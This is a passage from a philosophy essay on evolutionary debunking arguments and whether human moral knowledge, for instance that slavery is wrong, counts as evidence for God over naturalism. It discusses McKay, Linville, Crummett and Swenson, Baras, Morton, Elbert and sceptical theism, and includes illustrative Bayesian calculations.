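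Plantinga comes close to the second claim, since he thinks that warrant requires proper function and that naturalism cannot account for it. According to Moral Apologetics' *The Case That Our Moral Knowledge Points Toward God*, Plantinga and R. Scott Smith doubt that people could know anything in a naturalistic world, while Mark Linville doubts only that they could have moral knowledge. Kieran Setiya makes a conditional version of the claim. Cutter's *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism* quotes his suggestion that if moral facts are independent of us, a story about God is "the only hope for ethical knowledge".

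The third, more modest claim is that people might have had moral knowledge without God, but that this would have been more surprising.

None of the three claims implies that God grounds moral facts. Someone could believe that slavery would be wrong whether or not God existed, but that without God nobody would have found out. Richard Swinburne similarly thinks that the most basic moral truths are necessary and that their existence does little to support theism, but that people's awareness of them needs an explanation. Craig, however, holds that there would be no objective values or duties without God, and Robert Adams identifies moral obligations with God's commands.

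A weaker claim related to the first is harder to dismiss. A woman who believes, with good reason, that a clock has stopped cannot learn the time from it, even if it is working perfectly. Similarly, if naturalism implies that human moral faculties are untrustworthy, a naturalist who realises this may not be entitled to trust hers, even if God made them reliable. This is the first of Crummett and Swenson's two arguments. They say that naturalists will have trouble rationally keeping both their naturalism and their belief that people have a lot of moral knowledge. The problem would not affect an atheist farmhand who had never thought about it, but a naturalist who found the argument convincing might no longer have moral knowledge.

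In *Might God Help Explain Moral Knowledge?*, Baggett (2023) describes theism as a potential "defeater-defeater". Someone who believes that God guided evolution can still trust conscience after learning how it evolved, just as the factory visitor can trust her eyes again once she knows that the red lights are off.

### From Swinburne to Crummett and Swenson

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* describes several versions of the argument. In a 2004 version, Swinburne argues that many animals help others of their species without having moral beliefs, so evolution could have made people helpful without giving them moral beliefs either. God, however, would have had a reason to make people aware of morality, because they could then choose freely between good and evil. Swinburne thinks this supports theism only a little, but he combines it with other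 phenomena that he also thinks are more likely if God exists.

His evidence is that people are aware of morality at all, but a naturalist can question how surprising that is. Affection alone may lead a wolf to share food, but people also make agreements with strangers, and someone who believes that she must keep her word may keep it even after she stops feeling goodwill.

Linville's argument, published in 2009, concerns knowledge. Moral Apologetics' *Mark Linville’s Argument from Evolutionary Naturalism, Part I* gives it in this form, where "evolutionary naturalism" means naturalism together with a Darwinian account of human origins:

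1. If evolutionary naturalism is true, human morality comes from natural selection.
2. If that is where it comes from, nobody has moral knowledge.
3. There is moral knowledge.
4. So evolutionary naturalism is false.

In an earlier version, the second premise was that there would be no objective moral facts. That was too strong, because a belief with a bad origin can still be true. The revised premise is only that evolution undercuts whatever warrant moral beliefs might have had.

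The conclusion does not mention God. In Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Linville himself names two other things that might have guided the process: a Platonic craftsman, or value, which Thomas Nagel suggests helps direct the course of nature. Linville also argues that even if Wielenberg is correct that it has always been true that thinking beings would have rights, it is remarkable luck that a purposeless universe produced any thinking beings. But this concerns why moral agents exist, and a naturalist who could not explain that might still be able to explain how such agents learn moral truths.

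In 2012, Angus Ritchie presented non-theists with a dilemma. Expressivists and other subjectivists can explain why people make the moral judgements they do, but they take away morality's objective authority. Objectivists preserve that authority, but they struggle to explain how people became able to make true moral judgements, unless something like God controlled the process. In 2016, David Baggett and Jerry Walls made moral knowledge part of a cumulative case for God.

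In their second argument, Crummett and Swenson consider a naturalist who is more certain that people have moral knowledge than that no lucky accident occurred, and who therefore accepts that one occurred. They grant that this may be rational, but argue that theism still explains moral knowledge better if the naturalist can say only that people were lucky. They add that other rivals to naturalism might also explain moral knowledge, and that naturalism may have advantages that outweigh this disadvantage.

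### McKay's argument

Noah McKay's argument of 2023 is the most explicit about probability. He assumes moral realism, and he uses "moral intuition" for a moral belief that people have before theorising and do not infer from other beliefs. The argument uses two propositions:

- **N:** The universe was not created by an intelligence with the will and the ability to give human beings true moral intuitions.
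- **K:** Some people have reached, or can reach, a body of moral belief that is largely accurate and complete. It contains many more true beliefs than false ones and covers the vast majority of the moral questions that matter in everyday life.

Naturalism implies N. The first half of the argument tries to show that K is very unlikely if N is true:

1. If N is true, the truth or falsity of moral intuitions makes no difference to how useful they are.
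2. If it makes no difference to their usefulness, it made no difference to which intuitions people ended up with.
3. If it made no difference to that, it is highly improbable that people's moral intuitions correspond closely to moral truths.
4. So, given N, such a correspondence is highly improbable.
5. K is true only if there is such a correspondence.
6. So K is highly improbable given N.

The second half brings in God:

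7. K is highly probable if N is false.
8. So, other things being equal, K makes N less probable than its denial.
9. If that is so, then, other things being equal, K makes theism more probable than naturalism.
10. So, other things being equal, K makes theism more probable than naturalism.

McKay applies the first two premises to social conventions as well. Like the critics of the appeal to reflection, he argues that any moral reasons people had for adopting a convention must ultimately rest on beliefs they held because those beliefs were useful.

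Although McKay describes his subject as moral knowledge, K is about accuracy. If everyone in a town formed moral opinions by tossing coins, and those opinions happened to be accurate, K would be true of them, but they would know no more than Colin does. K is also about moral belief as a whole, so it could be false even if Rosa knew that slavery is wrong.

N is broader than naturalism. On Nagel's view, the universe has basic laws that direct it towards valuable results, without a creator or designer. Derek Parfit and John Leslie suggest that the universe may be as it is because it is good for it to be that way. Cutter calls all views on which nature is ordered towards the good "axiarchism", and he includes theism. N would be true if Nagel were right, but a universe directed towards value might well produce people with mostly true moral beliefs. McKay could replace N with naturalism, but theism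 would then have to share any support from K with Nagel's view.

### Myrtle's Morality Machine

Linville's argument requires only that, if naturalism is true, people have no reason to think their moral beliefs are reliable. McKay's third premise is the stronger claim that their intuitions would probably be mistaken, not just that nobody could estimate the chance of their being right. In the terms used earlier, McKay wants a rebutting defeater for K, while Linville offers an undercutting one.

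He supports the premise with a story about Myrtle, an inventor who loves green Jell-O. She builds a machine that gives her husband, Bert, whatever moral beliefs will make him most likely to prepare some. One day Bert believes that every husband has a duty to make green Jell-O when the clock strikes. Another day, when he is angry with Myrtle, he believes that she deserves a punishment and that a serving of green Jell-O would be exactly severe enough. The beliefs the machine produces don't depend on moral facts, and nearly all of them are false.

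One might object that McKay has chosen a silly aim, so he describes an improved machine. Each time Myrtle flips the switch, it randomly picks a result that Bert could conceivably bring about and makes him believe he has an overriding duty to pursue it. He may feel bound to collect purple notebooks or to sell nuclear secrets to terrorists. If Bert knew where these beliefs came from, he should think most of them false. McKay says survival and reproduction are just one more possible aim, no more likely than a randomly chosen one to agree with what is really good.

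McKay answers the objection that natural selection's aims are not random by pointing out that Bert's beliefs are not random either, since the machine calculates them to achieve a definite result. They go wrong because the machine selects them for their effects rather than their truth.

This answer is incomplete, because the low probability in the second story depends on the aim being chosen at random. If Myrtle set the machine to reduce the number of people in pain, many of Bert's new beliefs would be roughly right, even though the machine would still choose them for their effects. The answer therefore depends on whether survival, or the cooperation that helped people survive, is as unlikely to lead to true moral beliefs as the aim of collecting purple notebooks.

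McKay's argument also relies on a moral intuition. Readers know that Bert's beliefs are false because they can tell that no husband has a duty to make Jell-O whenever a clock strikes. If they may rely on that intuition, they may presumably also rely on the intuition that keeping people alive is a better aim than collecting notebooks. Without any moral intuitions, they couldn't say that the machine's results are mostly false.

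McKay could drop the examples and argue from numbers alone, but that argument would treat all possible moral codes as equally likely to be true. There are a huge number of possible codes, including one on which, to use Street's example, a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If nobody may assume anything about which code is true, the chance that evolution led us to the right one seems as small as the chance of opening a safe with a random combination. But someone who thinks that morality is by its nature about how to treat others will think the code about purple things less likely to be true than one that forbids cruelty.

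### Whether cooperation is a random aim

If morality is at least partly about how to treat others, a process that favoured cooperation had some connection with morality's subject. Cooperation usually requires people to keep promises, return favours and refrain from attacking one another, and most moral realists think people ought to do these things anyway.

However, creatures can also cooperate by accepting a hierarchy. Crummett and Swenson quote Linville's example of wolves, whose lower-ranked members give way to the leader. Linville suggests that if wolves could think about morality, they would consider this a duty and the leader's interests more important than their own. Moral Apologetics' *Mark Linville’s Argument from Evolutionary Naturalism, Part III* applies the point to bargaining. Self-interested individuals may be under pressure to settle on equal shares, but wolves would start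 from different inclinations and might think an unequal division perfectly just. Humans can also cooperate on very unequal terms, as slaveholding societies show.

Suppose people face 100 everyday moral questions, 80 about their neighbours and 20 about outsiders. Selection for cooperation might lead them to answer 70 of the questions about neighbours correctly, but only 5 of those about outsiders. They would be right about 75 of the 100 questions, which might be enough to make K true, yet they could all think it permissible to enslave outsiders. A naturalist can therefore partly explain K without explaining Rosa's belief about slavery.

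To explain Rosa's belief, the naturalist can point out that people, unlike Bert, can examine their moral opinions over many years and discuss them with others. William FitzPatrick argues that careful reflection and moral education allow people to grasp the features that make a practice wrong, so they can come to believe it is wrong because it is in fact wrong. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (2023), McKay answers, much as Street does, that evolution shaped the ideas from which reflection starts. He compares someone who relies on reflection to a scientist whose only data are inaccurate, and who will not reach the truth by thinking harder about them.

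That is a fair description of people who begin with mostly false beliefs. But the people in the invented example begin with 70 true answers about their neighbours, which could help them correct the 15 false ones about outsiders. McKay's comparison is persuasive only if evolution left people with mostly bad data, which the story about the machine was supposed to show.

### If wrongness is a natural fact

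An ethical naturalist can reject McKay's first premise. On David Copp's view, roughly, an act is wrong if the moral code that would best serve society's needs prohibits it. If he is right, the belief that stealing is wrong is true because a ban on stealing serves those needs, and the belief is useful for much the same reason. Its truth would then seem to be closely related to its usefulness.

McKay replies that Copp may be mistaken about which natural fact wrongness is. For all anyone knows, stealing is wrong only if the best code for society requires people to steal. If that were so, the belief that stealing is wrong would be false but just as useful as it is now, since people would still be better off if nobody stole. McKay concludes that the belief's truth makes no difference to its usefulness, even if wrongness is a natural fact.

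One might object that this supposition is impossible, because if wrongness is identical to some natural property, it could not have been identical to another. McKay answers that the supposition need only be epistemically possible, meaning that it might be true for all anyone knows. Scientists reason the same way. They could work out that if water were not H₂O, a mole of water vapour would not have the same mass as a mole of hydrogen gas and half a mole of oxygen gas combined. That reasoning helped them discover what water is, although water could not have been anything else.

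McKay is right that people can reason usefully about impossible situations, but his test gives strange results elsewhere. The heat of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules. Suppose heat were instead stillness, as it might be for all an ancient farmer knows. The flames in his hearth are full of fast-moving molecules, so they would not be hot. They would still burn his hand, so believing that they are hot would be just as useful to him. By McKay's reasoning, the truth of this belief has nothing to do with its usefulness, which is absurd.

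McKay could answer that "heat" is a name for whatever burns hands and boils water, so the farmer's ignorance of physics does not leave it open that flames might burn him without being hot. In that case, the ethical naturalist needs to show that "wrong" works in a similar way. Crummett and Swenson give a reason to doubt that it does. They describe two planets:

- On the first, people point at boats and say "That's a nice car." They are not mistaken about cars, because in their language the word "car" means a boat.
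- On the second, people say that it is right to enslave left-handed people for even a tiny benefit to everyone else. Otherwise they use "right" and "wrong" much as people on earth do, and they agree that it is very important not to do what is wrong.

The people on the second planet seem to disagree with us and to be badly mistaken, rather than to mean something different by "right". So "right" does not simply refer to whatever a community uses it for, and a community's moral beliefs can be false even if everyone in it agrees.

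The example refutes the view that people's use of moral words guarantees that most of their moral beliefs are true, but Copp can accept that the people on the second planet are wrong. He can say that left-handed people have needs and belong to the society, so a code that allows others to enslave them does not best serve the society's needs. The people on the second planet would then be wrong about the same property that people on earth are talking about. A slaveholder would reply that the people he owns are not members of his society, and Copp must be able to explain why they are.

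McKay has shown that ethical naturalists need a reason to accept their account of wrongness, and that they cannot easily appeal to moral intuitions if those intuitions are under suspicion. He has not shown that truth would be irrelevant to usefulness if an account like Copp's were correct. The probability of K given N should therefore reflect both the case where such an account is correct and the case where it isn't. Suppose someone thinks that, if N is true, there is a 0.3 chance that some such account is correct, and she puts the probability of K at 0.7 if it is and 0.05 if it isn't. For her, the probability of K given N is (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.05), or 0.245. To make this figure very low, McKay has to persuade her that ethical naturalism is very unlikely to be true, and his argument from epistemic possibility doesn't do that.

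### An Aristotelian reply

Fernández Gel (2026), in *Objectively Wrong!*, draws on Aristotle to defend morality without God, mainly against Craig's claim that God grounds moral facts. On the Aristotelian view, human beings have a nature with an end, which is to flourish as human beings. Actions are good if they contribute to this end and bad if they detract from it, just as some foods are healthy and others are not. Fernández Gel argues that all this would be true whether or not God existed, as long as human beings had the same nature.

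He considers the evolutionary argument the most promising theistic response and offers two replies to it. In the first, the Aristotelian accepts that morality differs between species. Darwin's bee-like women would have had a different nature, and so a different good. Their belief that they ought to kill their brothers could be true of them, while the belief that parents ought to care for their children is true of human beings. The truth of these beliefs would not require a lucky coincidence, because the same evolutionary history that gave a species its moral inclinations also gave it the nature that determines its good.

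The reply is consistent, but Fernández Gel admits that it is troubling, since it could make killing a brother or a daughter obligatory for some rational creatures. It also helps less with slavery than it appears to. Human beings seem to have evolved a tendency to favour their own group as well as a capacity for sympathy. If every natural inclination showed what was good for people, enslaving outsiders might be part of a good human life. If only some do, people need a way to find out which ones, and they might be mistaken.

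Fernández Gel's second reply is that reason brings a good of its own. A rational bee might feel a strong urge to kill her daughter and still recognise that her daughter, as a rational being, has a dignity that forbids it. This explains much better what is wrong with slavery. But he concedes that naturalists would then have to explain how dignity fits into a natural world, and how creatures that can recognise it came to exist without an enormous coincidence.

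The Aristotelian may not be a metaphysical naturalist in the sense used here, because she believes that nature contains purposes. She might try to explain those purposes by natural selection, as Graham explains the function of a heart. But selection favours whatever helps creatures leave descendants, and that may have included enslaving outsiders, as in the earlier case of the raiding party.

### Putting numbers on the argument

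McKay's conclusion includes the phrase "other things being equal", so it does not say how probable God's existence is. Bayes' theorem, which tells people how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what is missing. If T is theism and, to keep things simple, N is the only alternative, then:

P(T | K) ÷ P(N | K) = [P(T) ÷ P(N)] × [P(K | T) ÷ P(K | N)]

Here "P(T | K)" means the probability of theism given K. The first bracket contains the prior odds, which are how probable theism was compared with N before anyone considered K. The second contains the likelihood ratio, which is how probable K is if theism is true compared with how probable it is if N is true.

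Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.2 for theism, so the prior odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. She gives K a probability of 0.8 if God exists and 0.1 if N is true, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The new odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the probability of theism rises to 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. If she raises the probability of K given N to 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.33 and the new odds to about 0.33, so the probability of theism rises only to 0.25. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

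| Prior probability of theism | P(K \| T) | P(K \| N) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of theism given K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.245 | 3.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.008 |

K favours theism in every row, because K is always more probable given theism (0.8) than given N, but it makes theism more probable than not in only two rows. Someone who finds Myrtle's machine a good model of evolution will choose a figure like 0.1 for the probability of K given N. The figure will be closer to 0.6 for someone who thinks that selection for cooperation would get people roughly halfway to the truth and that reflection could take them further. People can also dispute the figure of 0.8 for theism.

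The last row represents an atheist who thinks that theism is barely worth considering. Crummett and Swenson illustrate a similar attitude with a document that disappears from a locked safe. A flying spaghetti monster that could reach through the door would explain the disappearance, but nobody should believe this explanation, because the monster is so improbable to begin with. They argue that theism is simple, because all of God's essential attributes follow from one property, perfection, and that it therefore deserves a higher prior probability than the monster, which is complicated and arbitrary. An atheist who rejects this argument can accept everything Crummett and Swenson say about moral knowledge and remain an atheist.

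The calculation also changes if there are more than two possibilities. Suppose someone gives theism a prior probability of 0.2, Nagel's kind of purposive universe 0.1 and naturalism 0.7, and thinks that K has a probability of 0.8 on either of the first two and 0.1 on the third. After taking K into account, she should give theism about 0.52, the purposive universe 0.26 and naturalism 0.23. Naturalism has become much less probable, but theism is only slightly more probable than not.

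Swinburne's more modest approach doesn't require any single piece of evidence to be strong. If four independent phenomena each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of theism, their combined ratio would be about 5, which would raise a prior probability of 0.2 to about 0.56. But the phenomena may not be independent, because whatever made one of them likely in a universe without God might make the others likely too.

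All these calculations assume that people already know K. On the first row's figures, the probability of K before considering any evidence for it should be only (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.1), or 0.24. McKay says that practically everyone believes K and that rejecting it is almost psychologically impossible. But a moral sceptic can admit that she finds K irresistible and still ask whether it is true. If her only grounds for K were her moral intuitions, and she was already confident that N was true, McKay's argument would give her a reason to doubt K.

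Cutter reports that Bedke objects to one form of moral realism because people could be reliable about morality only if "something like a god" had arranged the match between moral facts and the causal order. Bedke and McKay can agree on how improbable such a match would be without God, but McKay responds by giving up naturalism, while Bedke rejects that form of realism. Cutter accepts that his own argument will not persuade people who are as sure of naturalism as they are that torturing cats is wrong. But he suspects that many philosophers regard naturalism as only a respectable conjecture and moral realism as close to non-negotiable, and the argument gives them some reason to give up naturalism.

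## Whether God would explain moral knowledge

McKay's argument that moral knowledge supports theism requires such knowledge to be likely if God exists, not just unlikely if he doesn't. Philosophers often take this for granted. Morton, in *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?*, points out that most of those who say so spend no more than a short paragraph or a footnote on it. The explanation they have in mind seems to be this:

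1. God knows the moral truths.
2. God is able to give people faculties that lead them to those truths.
3. God has a reason to do so, and no stronger reason not to.
4. So if God exists, people probably have a good deal of moral knowledge.

God's ability is the easiest part to defend, since an all-powerful being could presumably shape human faculties, including through evolution. Cutter describes several ways this could happen. God might intervene at crucial moments to favour certain mutations, much as a government might support useful firms that would fail in open competition. He might choose laws and starting conditions that lead to the right result without intervention. Or he might give human beings, late in their evolution, a rational soul that can grasp basic moral truths. He could also steer cultural change, which matters for slavery because opinion about it changed too fast for genes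 to explain.

The theist has to make it plausible that God actually gave people moral knowledge, rather than merely that God could have, because, as Morton notes, debunkers argue that people don't have such knowledge if moral realism is true, not that they couldn't possibly have it.

### How God knows right from wrong

If moral truths depend on God, it is fairly easy to see how he knows them. Perhaps keeping promises is right because God wants people to keep them, in which case he only has to know what he wants. Crummett and Swenson worry that this makes morality arbitrary. On this view, God can't want people to keep promises because it is right, since that would be circular.

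A theist can say that God opposes slavery because he is loving by nature. But is love good only because God happens to be loving? According to Morton, Robert Adams holds that other good things are good because they resemble God, who is the supreme good. On that view, God's love does not have to meet any further standard. This reply avoids the circularity, but it will not satisfy people who think that cruelty would be bad whatever God was like.

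Philosophers dispute whether a theist has to make moral truths depend on God. In *God and Morality*, Jeffrey complains that philosophers in this debate often say too little about what God is like to support their conclusions. Mark Murphy, for instance, argues that a perfect being must be sovereign, meaning that he is the source of everything and has immediate control over it, so God would be the source of the moral laws too. Jeffrey replies that not everyone who believes in a perfect being has to accept this. On Yujin Nagasawa's account, for example, God has the best consistent combination of perfections, and his love for people might limit his control over the norms they live by.

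Crummett and Swenson prefer an explanation that appeals to God's essence. If you tried to turn a man called Bob into a tree, you would kill him, because Bob isn't the kind of thing that can be a tree. Similarly, traditional theists think God isn't the kind of thing that can have false beliefs about morality. So if he exists, he must know that slavery is wrong.

God's perfection implies that he could not lack moral knowledge, but it doesn't explain how he comes to have it. Similarly, the fact that a perfect clock never loses time doesn't explain how it keeps time.

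Baras (2017), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, builds an objection on this gap. It is aimed at theists who hold that some moral or mathematical facts are independent of God. He starts from an argument of Hartry Field's about mathematics, which Field illustrates with a couple called John and Judy. Suppose you think there is nothing going on between them, but people keep seeing them close together in cinemas, cafés and museums for a year. You would not be satisfied with one explanation of John's movements and a separate one of Judy's. You would start to suspect a relationship. Field thinks a theory is in trouble if it implies a massive match of this kind and there is a principled reason to think that nothing could explain it. Baras applies the idea to God:

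1. Theistic Platonists believe in a massive match between God's beliefs and facts that depend on no mind and cause nothing.
2. If a theory implies a massive match that we have principled reason to think is unexplainable, we have a reason to reject it.
3. We have such a reason here, because God's beliefs and the facts are independent of each other and nobody has yet explained the match.
4. So we have a reason to reject theistic Platonism.

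The same reasoning, applied to human beliefs instead of God's, is supposed to raise a problem for the atheist. Baras concludes that a theist like Swinburne, who thinks some moral truths are independent of God, has only moved the problem from human beliefs to God's.

Katherin Rogers suggested to Baras that we should not expect to explain God's beliefs, since we cannot study him as we study human beings. Baras answers that the match between human moral beliefs and moral facts seemed unexplainable because nothing connects the two, not because of any limit on what we can study, and that the same is true of God's beliefs.

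Joshua Thurow raised an objection closer to Crummett and Swenson's view. If God is necessarily all-knowing, perhaps his knowledge needs no explanation. Baras replies that God would also have to exist necessarily, and people seem able to conceive of a world without him. In any case, necessary truths can call for explanation. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who had checked it only up to 100 would have grounds to think that either it is false or there is a reason it is true.

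Baras accepts the solution that moral facts might be able to act on God, who perceives them, but not on anything in nature, although he finds it counterintuitive. Cutter favours a similar account, in which God perceives moral truths directly with his intellect. On this account, a fact perceived in this way is part of the perception itself, so it helps to explain any belief based on that perception.

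An atheist may ask why Rosa couldn't perceive moral truths in the same way without God's help. Cutter concedes that naturalism, as he defines it, allows this. But he thinks it would be odd for a purposeless universe to have a basic law by which brains make contact with abstract truths once they become complex enough.

Baras's argument works well against a theist who objects to naturalism only because it leaves the match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts unexplained. It is less damaging to a theist who compares how likely human moral knowledge is under theism and under naturalism. Her hypothesis includes God's moral knowledge, so it may make human moral knowledge likely even if nobody can explain God's. But a being with unexplained knowledge of independent facts may be less likely to exist in the first place.

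### Why God would want people to know it too

God might know that slavery is wrong and keep it to himself, but the obvious answer is that a good God wouldn't. Cutter says there is great value in creatures who can form correct moral beliefs and act on them, and that people may need this ability to be morally responsible. Morton similarly argues on the theist's behalf that a morally perfect being would want his creatures to be good, and that human beings can't be good without moral knowledge.

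Morton then points out that these are moral claims. Critics say Enoch assumes what is in dispute when he defends moral knowledge by starting from the claim that survival is good. If that objection is fair, it applies equally to a theist who starts from a claim about what a good being would want. Both break a rule Morton calls "No Moral Claims", which forbids using a substantive moral premise to answer this kind of sceptical argument. He thinks the rule is plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it is true. If it is false, naturalists can use Enoch's answer and the theist has no special advantage.

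He does argue that the rule should be narrower in two ways. First, it should apply only to claims that help explain why people have moral knowledge, not to conditions that merely allow the explanation to work. If Morton walks to a shop because he wants a Dr Pepper, his desire explains the walk. He would have stayed at home if he had wanted that more, but the absence of a stronger desire to stay isn't part of the explanation. Any answer to a moral sceptic depends on there being no evil demon who deceives everyone, so a rule that also excluded such conditions would exclude every answer.

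The rule should also apply only to moral claims that are true independently of anyone's attitudes, since those are the only ones the debunker attacks. A moral realist can allow that some other moral truths depend on attitudes. So the theist needs to find an attitude of God's that gives him a reason to provide moral knowledge, and that he doesn't have because of some further independent moral truth. Morton suggests two:

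- **Love.** God loves people and wants what is good for them. It is good for them to resemble God, because this makes them happier or satisfies more of their desires. Moral knowledge makes them resemble him, since he knows the moral truths, and it helps them do what they have moral reason to do, as he does.
- **Glory.** God wants to be glorified, and wants this for its own sake. Creatures who resemble him glorify him, and moral knowledge makes them resemble him.

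Both answers mention moral truth, but Morton argues that they don't rely on any particular view of it. God would know whether lying was wrong, whatever the answer was, and people who knew the answer would resemble him in that respect. These claims would therefore be true whatever people had moral reason to do, which Morton takes as a sign that they aren't substantive moral claims.

Morton admits a weakness in the answer about glory, which is that God may want to be glorified only because it is good. Love, he says, seems "as good a place as any to end an explanation". But other reasons could still outweigh love. Morton assumes that God has no stronger reason to leave people ignorant, and he treats this as a condition that merely allows the explanation to work, like the absence of a deceiving demon. However, nobody has any evidence of demons, whereas people were wrong about slavery for thousands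 of years, and if God exists, he had some reason to permit that.

Non-theistic realists can't use either answer, because both begin with God's attitudes. Morton concludes that theists are better placed to reply to the sceptic. But his account also covers moral knowledge among people who don't believe in God. Tomas Bogardus suggests that God might reveal moral truths through scripture or the inner testimony of the Holy Spirit, but Morton thinks that people who learned them this way would have to recognise God's authority. If God instead shaped ordinary human faculties, an atheist farmhand could know that flogging is wrong without accepting any scripture.

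### The record of moral error

If God wants people to know right from wrong, it is surprising that so many have been wrong about something as serious as slavery. According to Secular Frontier's *God, Last Night’s Republication Debate, and Moral Disagreement* (2015), moral disagreement is a weak objection to objective morality but a strong objection to theism. Elbert (2021), in *God and the Problem of Blameless Moral Ignorance*, turns moral ignorance into an argument that God does not exist:

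1. A morally perfect God would want all rational agents to act morally.
2. If there were such a God, everyone who was not to blame for her ignorance would know enough to guide her on fundamental moral questions.
3. Some people who are not to blame do not know enough.
4. So there is no such God.

Slavery is one of Elbert's main examples. He lists Paul, Augustine, Aquinas, Luther and Calvin among the Christians who thought it was sometimes permissible, while others believed the Bible showed it was always wrong. It seems unlikely that everyone on the mistaken side was insincere or careless. The planter's daughter is an even clearer case of a sincere mistake, since she was a child who trusted the adults around her.

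A theist might reply that people have to learn from one another, and that this sometimes spreads mistakes. Elbert answers that God could have given everyone a conscience, or a power of moral reasoning, strong enough to overcome bad teaching. A theist might also reply that moral progress is good and requires people to start out ignorant. Elbert doubts that it is better to start out ignorant than to know from the beginning. He adds that a just God would not make one person suffer greatly for the sake of another's moral development. This is a strong point about slavery, because the people who suffered for the planters' moral development were mostly the enslaved.

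Perhaps God gave people moral knowledge through history. Cutter quotes Peter van Inwagen's view that typical human beings see nothing wrong with genocide, and that people now know better because of Israel and the Church. Christian apologists also trace the idea of universal human rights to Christianity. Cutter does not decide how much of this is true. People might have reached the same ideas without Christianity, or its moral teaching might have spread because it was correct even though its account of God was not. Elbert's list suggests at least that the influence was slow, since some of the Church's greatest thinkers did not conclude that slavery was always wrong.

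Cutter also doubts that people's natural moral inclinations are much better than those other animals would have if they could reason. He mentions this as a weakness in the argument that unguided evolution could easily have given people worse inclinations. But it is awkward for theists too, because if human inclinations are no better than those of wolves, they are weak evidence that God guided biological evolution towards moral truth.

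The pattern of moral error matters as well as the amount. People have generally judged better about how to treat their neighbours than about how to treat outsiders, which is roughly what one would expect if selection had favoured cooperation within groups. A theist who accepts evolution can accommodate this pattern, but she still has to explain why God allowed it. She can't count people's moral successes as evidence for God and ignore their failures.

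Naturalists who believe in moral knowledge have a similar problem. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that anyone who thinks people know a great many moral truths should explain why human populations haven't converged on them. He criticises the popular answer that many false moral beliefs result from ignorance of non-moral facts. But naturalists don't claim that anyone was trying to make people's moral beliefs accurate, so widespread error is less surprising on their view than on theism.

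Coley (2022), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Normative Arguments Against Theism*, questions whether every atheist is entitled to object to theism on moral grounds. An atheist who accepts the evolutionary argument should distrust her moral judgements, including the judgement that God ought not to permit suffering. Presumably she should also distrust the judgement that a good God would not leave people in blameless ignorance. This criticism is fair if she asserts these premises herself. But she can instead borrow the theist's claim that God has a strong reason to give people moral knowledge, and ask why God gave them so little.

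### If nobody can judge God's reasons

Many theists answer questions of this kind by saying that humans are in no position to judge God's reasons for permitting evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes how this view developed in response to arguments from suffering. In one well-known example, a fawn burns to death in a forest fire, and nobody can think of any good that would justify God in allowing it. Sceptical theists say this doesn't show that there is no such good. Similarly, a beginner at chess may not see how a grandmaster's move will help, even though he knows the grandmaster is trying to win.

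Elbert thinks this defence fails for moral ignorance. He argues that if some great good justified slavery, then slavery would be permissible and the people who believed so would not have been mistaken. But what justifies God may not justify the planter. The Stanford entry reports a distinction of Stephen Wykstra's that helps explain why. A mother may be right to let her son skip his homework, so that he can learn responsibility, even though he ought to do it and his low marks are no use to anyone. In the same way, God might have a good reason not to prevent slavery although nobody has a good reason to practise it.

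The defence raises another problem for the argument from moral knowledge to God. If we can't judge God's reasons, it is hard to see how we could know that he would want people to have moral knowledge. He might have a reason to leave them in ignorance or to deceive them. The encyclopedia's example is a God who makes the earth look very old when it is young. He could also have made slavery seem wrong to Rosa when it isn't, for some good she couldn't understand.

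Michael Bergmann replies that people can know things about the world without first ruling out divine deception. An externalist can say that Rosa knows slavery is wrong if her belief has the right source, even if she can't prove that God isn't deceiving her. This is a reasonable defence of her knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use that knowledge as evidence for God. A theist who uses it that way has to say what God would probably do, which requires a judgement about his reasons.

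She would probably do best to limit her scepticism. The beginner can predict that the grandmaster will try to win, although he can't predict each move. A theist can likewise expect a loving God to give people some moral knowledge without knowing why he let the planter's daughter grow up misled. But the more she relies on God's unknown reasons, the less sure she can be that he would give people moral knowledge, and a probability of 0.8 may then be too high.

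Critics also say that sceptical theism would paralyse people who had to decide what to do. Suppose the farmhand could stop the flogging. As a theist, he believes that if it goes ahead God has a good reason for permitting it, and as a sceptical theist, he doesn't expect to be able to see what the reason is. He may wonder whether he would be preventing some greater good by stepping in. Sceptical theists have several replies:

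- Wykstra's distinction helps here too. The good may lie in God's leaving people free to help one another, not in the flogging itself. The farmhand would spoil nothing by stopping it.
- Bergmann and Michael Rea say that a theist can rely on God's commands to prevent evil. But Panchuk (2021), in *Has God Indeed Said?*, argues that sceptical theists lose an important reason for rejecting apparent commands to do cruel things, since they can't say with any confidence what a good God would not command. They would then have trouble answering a preacher who claimed that God had authorised slavery.
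- Others suggest that what people know about good and evil may be a fair sample of what matters to human duties, even if it is a poor sample of what matters to God's. The Stanford entry notes that nobody has developed this reply at length, and that Street finds it less promising than it looks.
- Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that any scepticism about duty comes from one's moral theory. If people's duties depend on all the consequences of their acts, nobody knows them very well, whether or not God exists. If duties depend on facts within people's reach, sceptical theism doesn't put those facts out of reach.

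Maitzen observes in *Agnosticism, Skeptical Theism, and Moral Obligation* that Howard-Snyder answers the objection only as it applies to the sceptical part of the view. An atheist who doesn't know all the consequences of stopping the flogging has no particular reason to think the flogging serves some purpose, but the farmhand does, because he also believes in God. Wykstra's distinction therefore seems the more useful reply, since it explains how God could be right to permit the flogging and the farmhand right to stop it.

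### A universe ordered to the good

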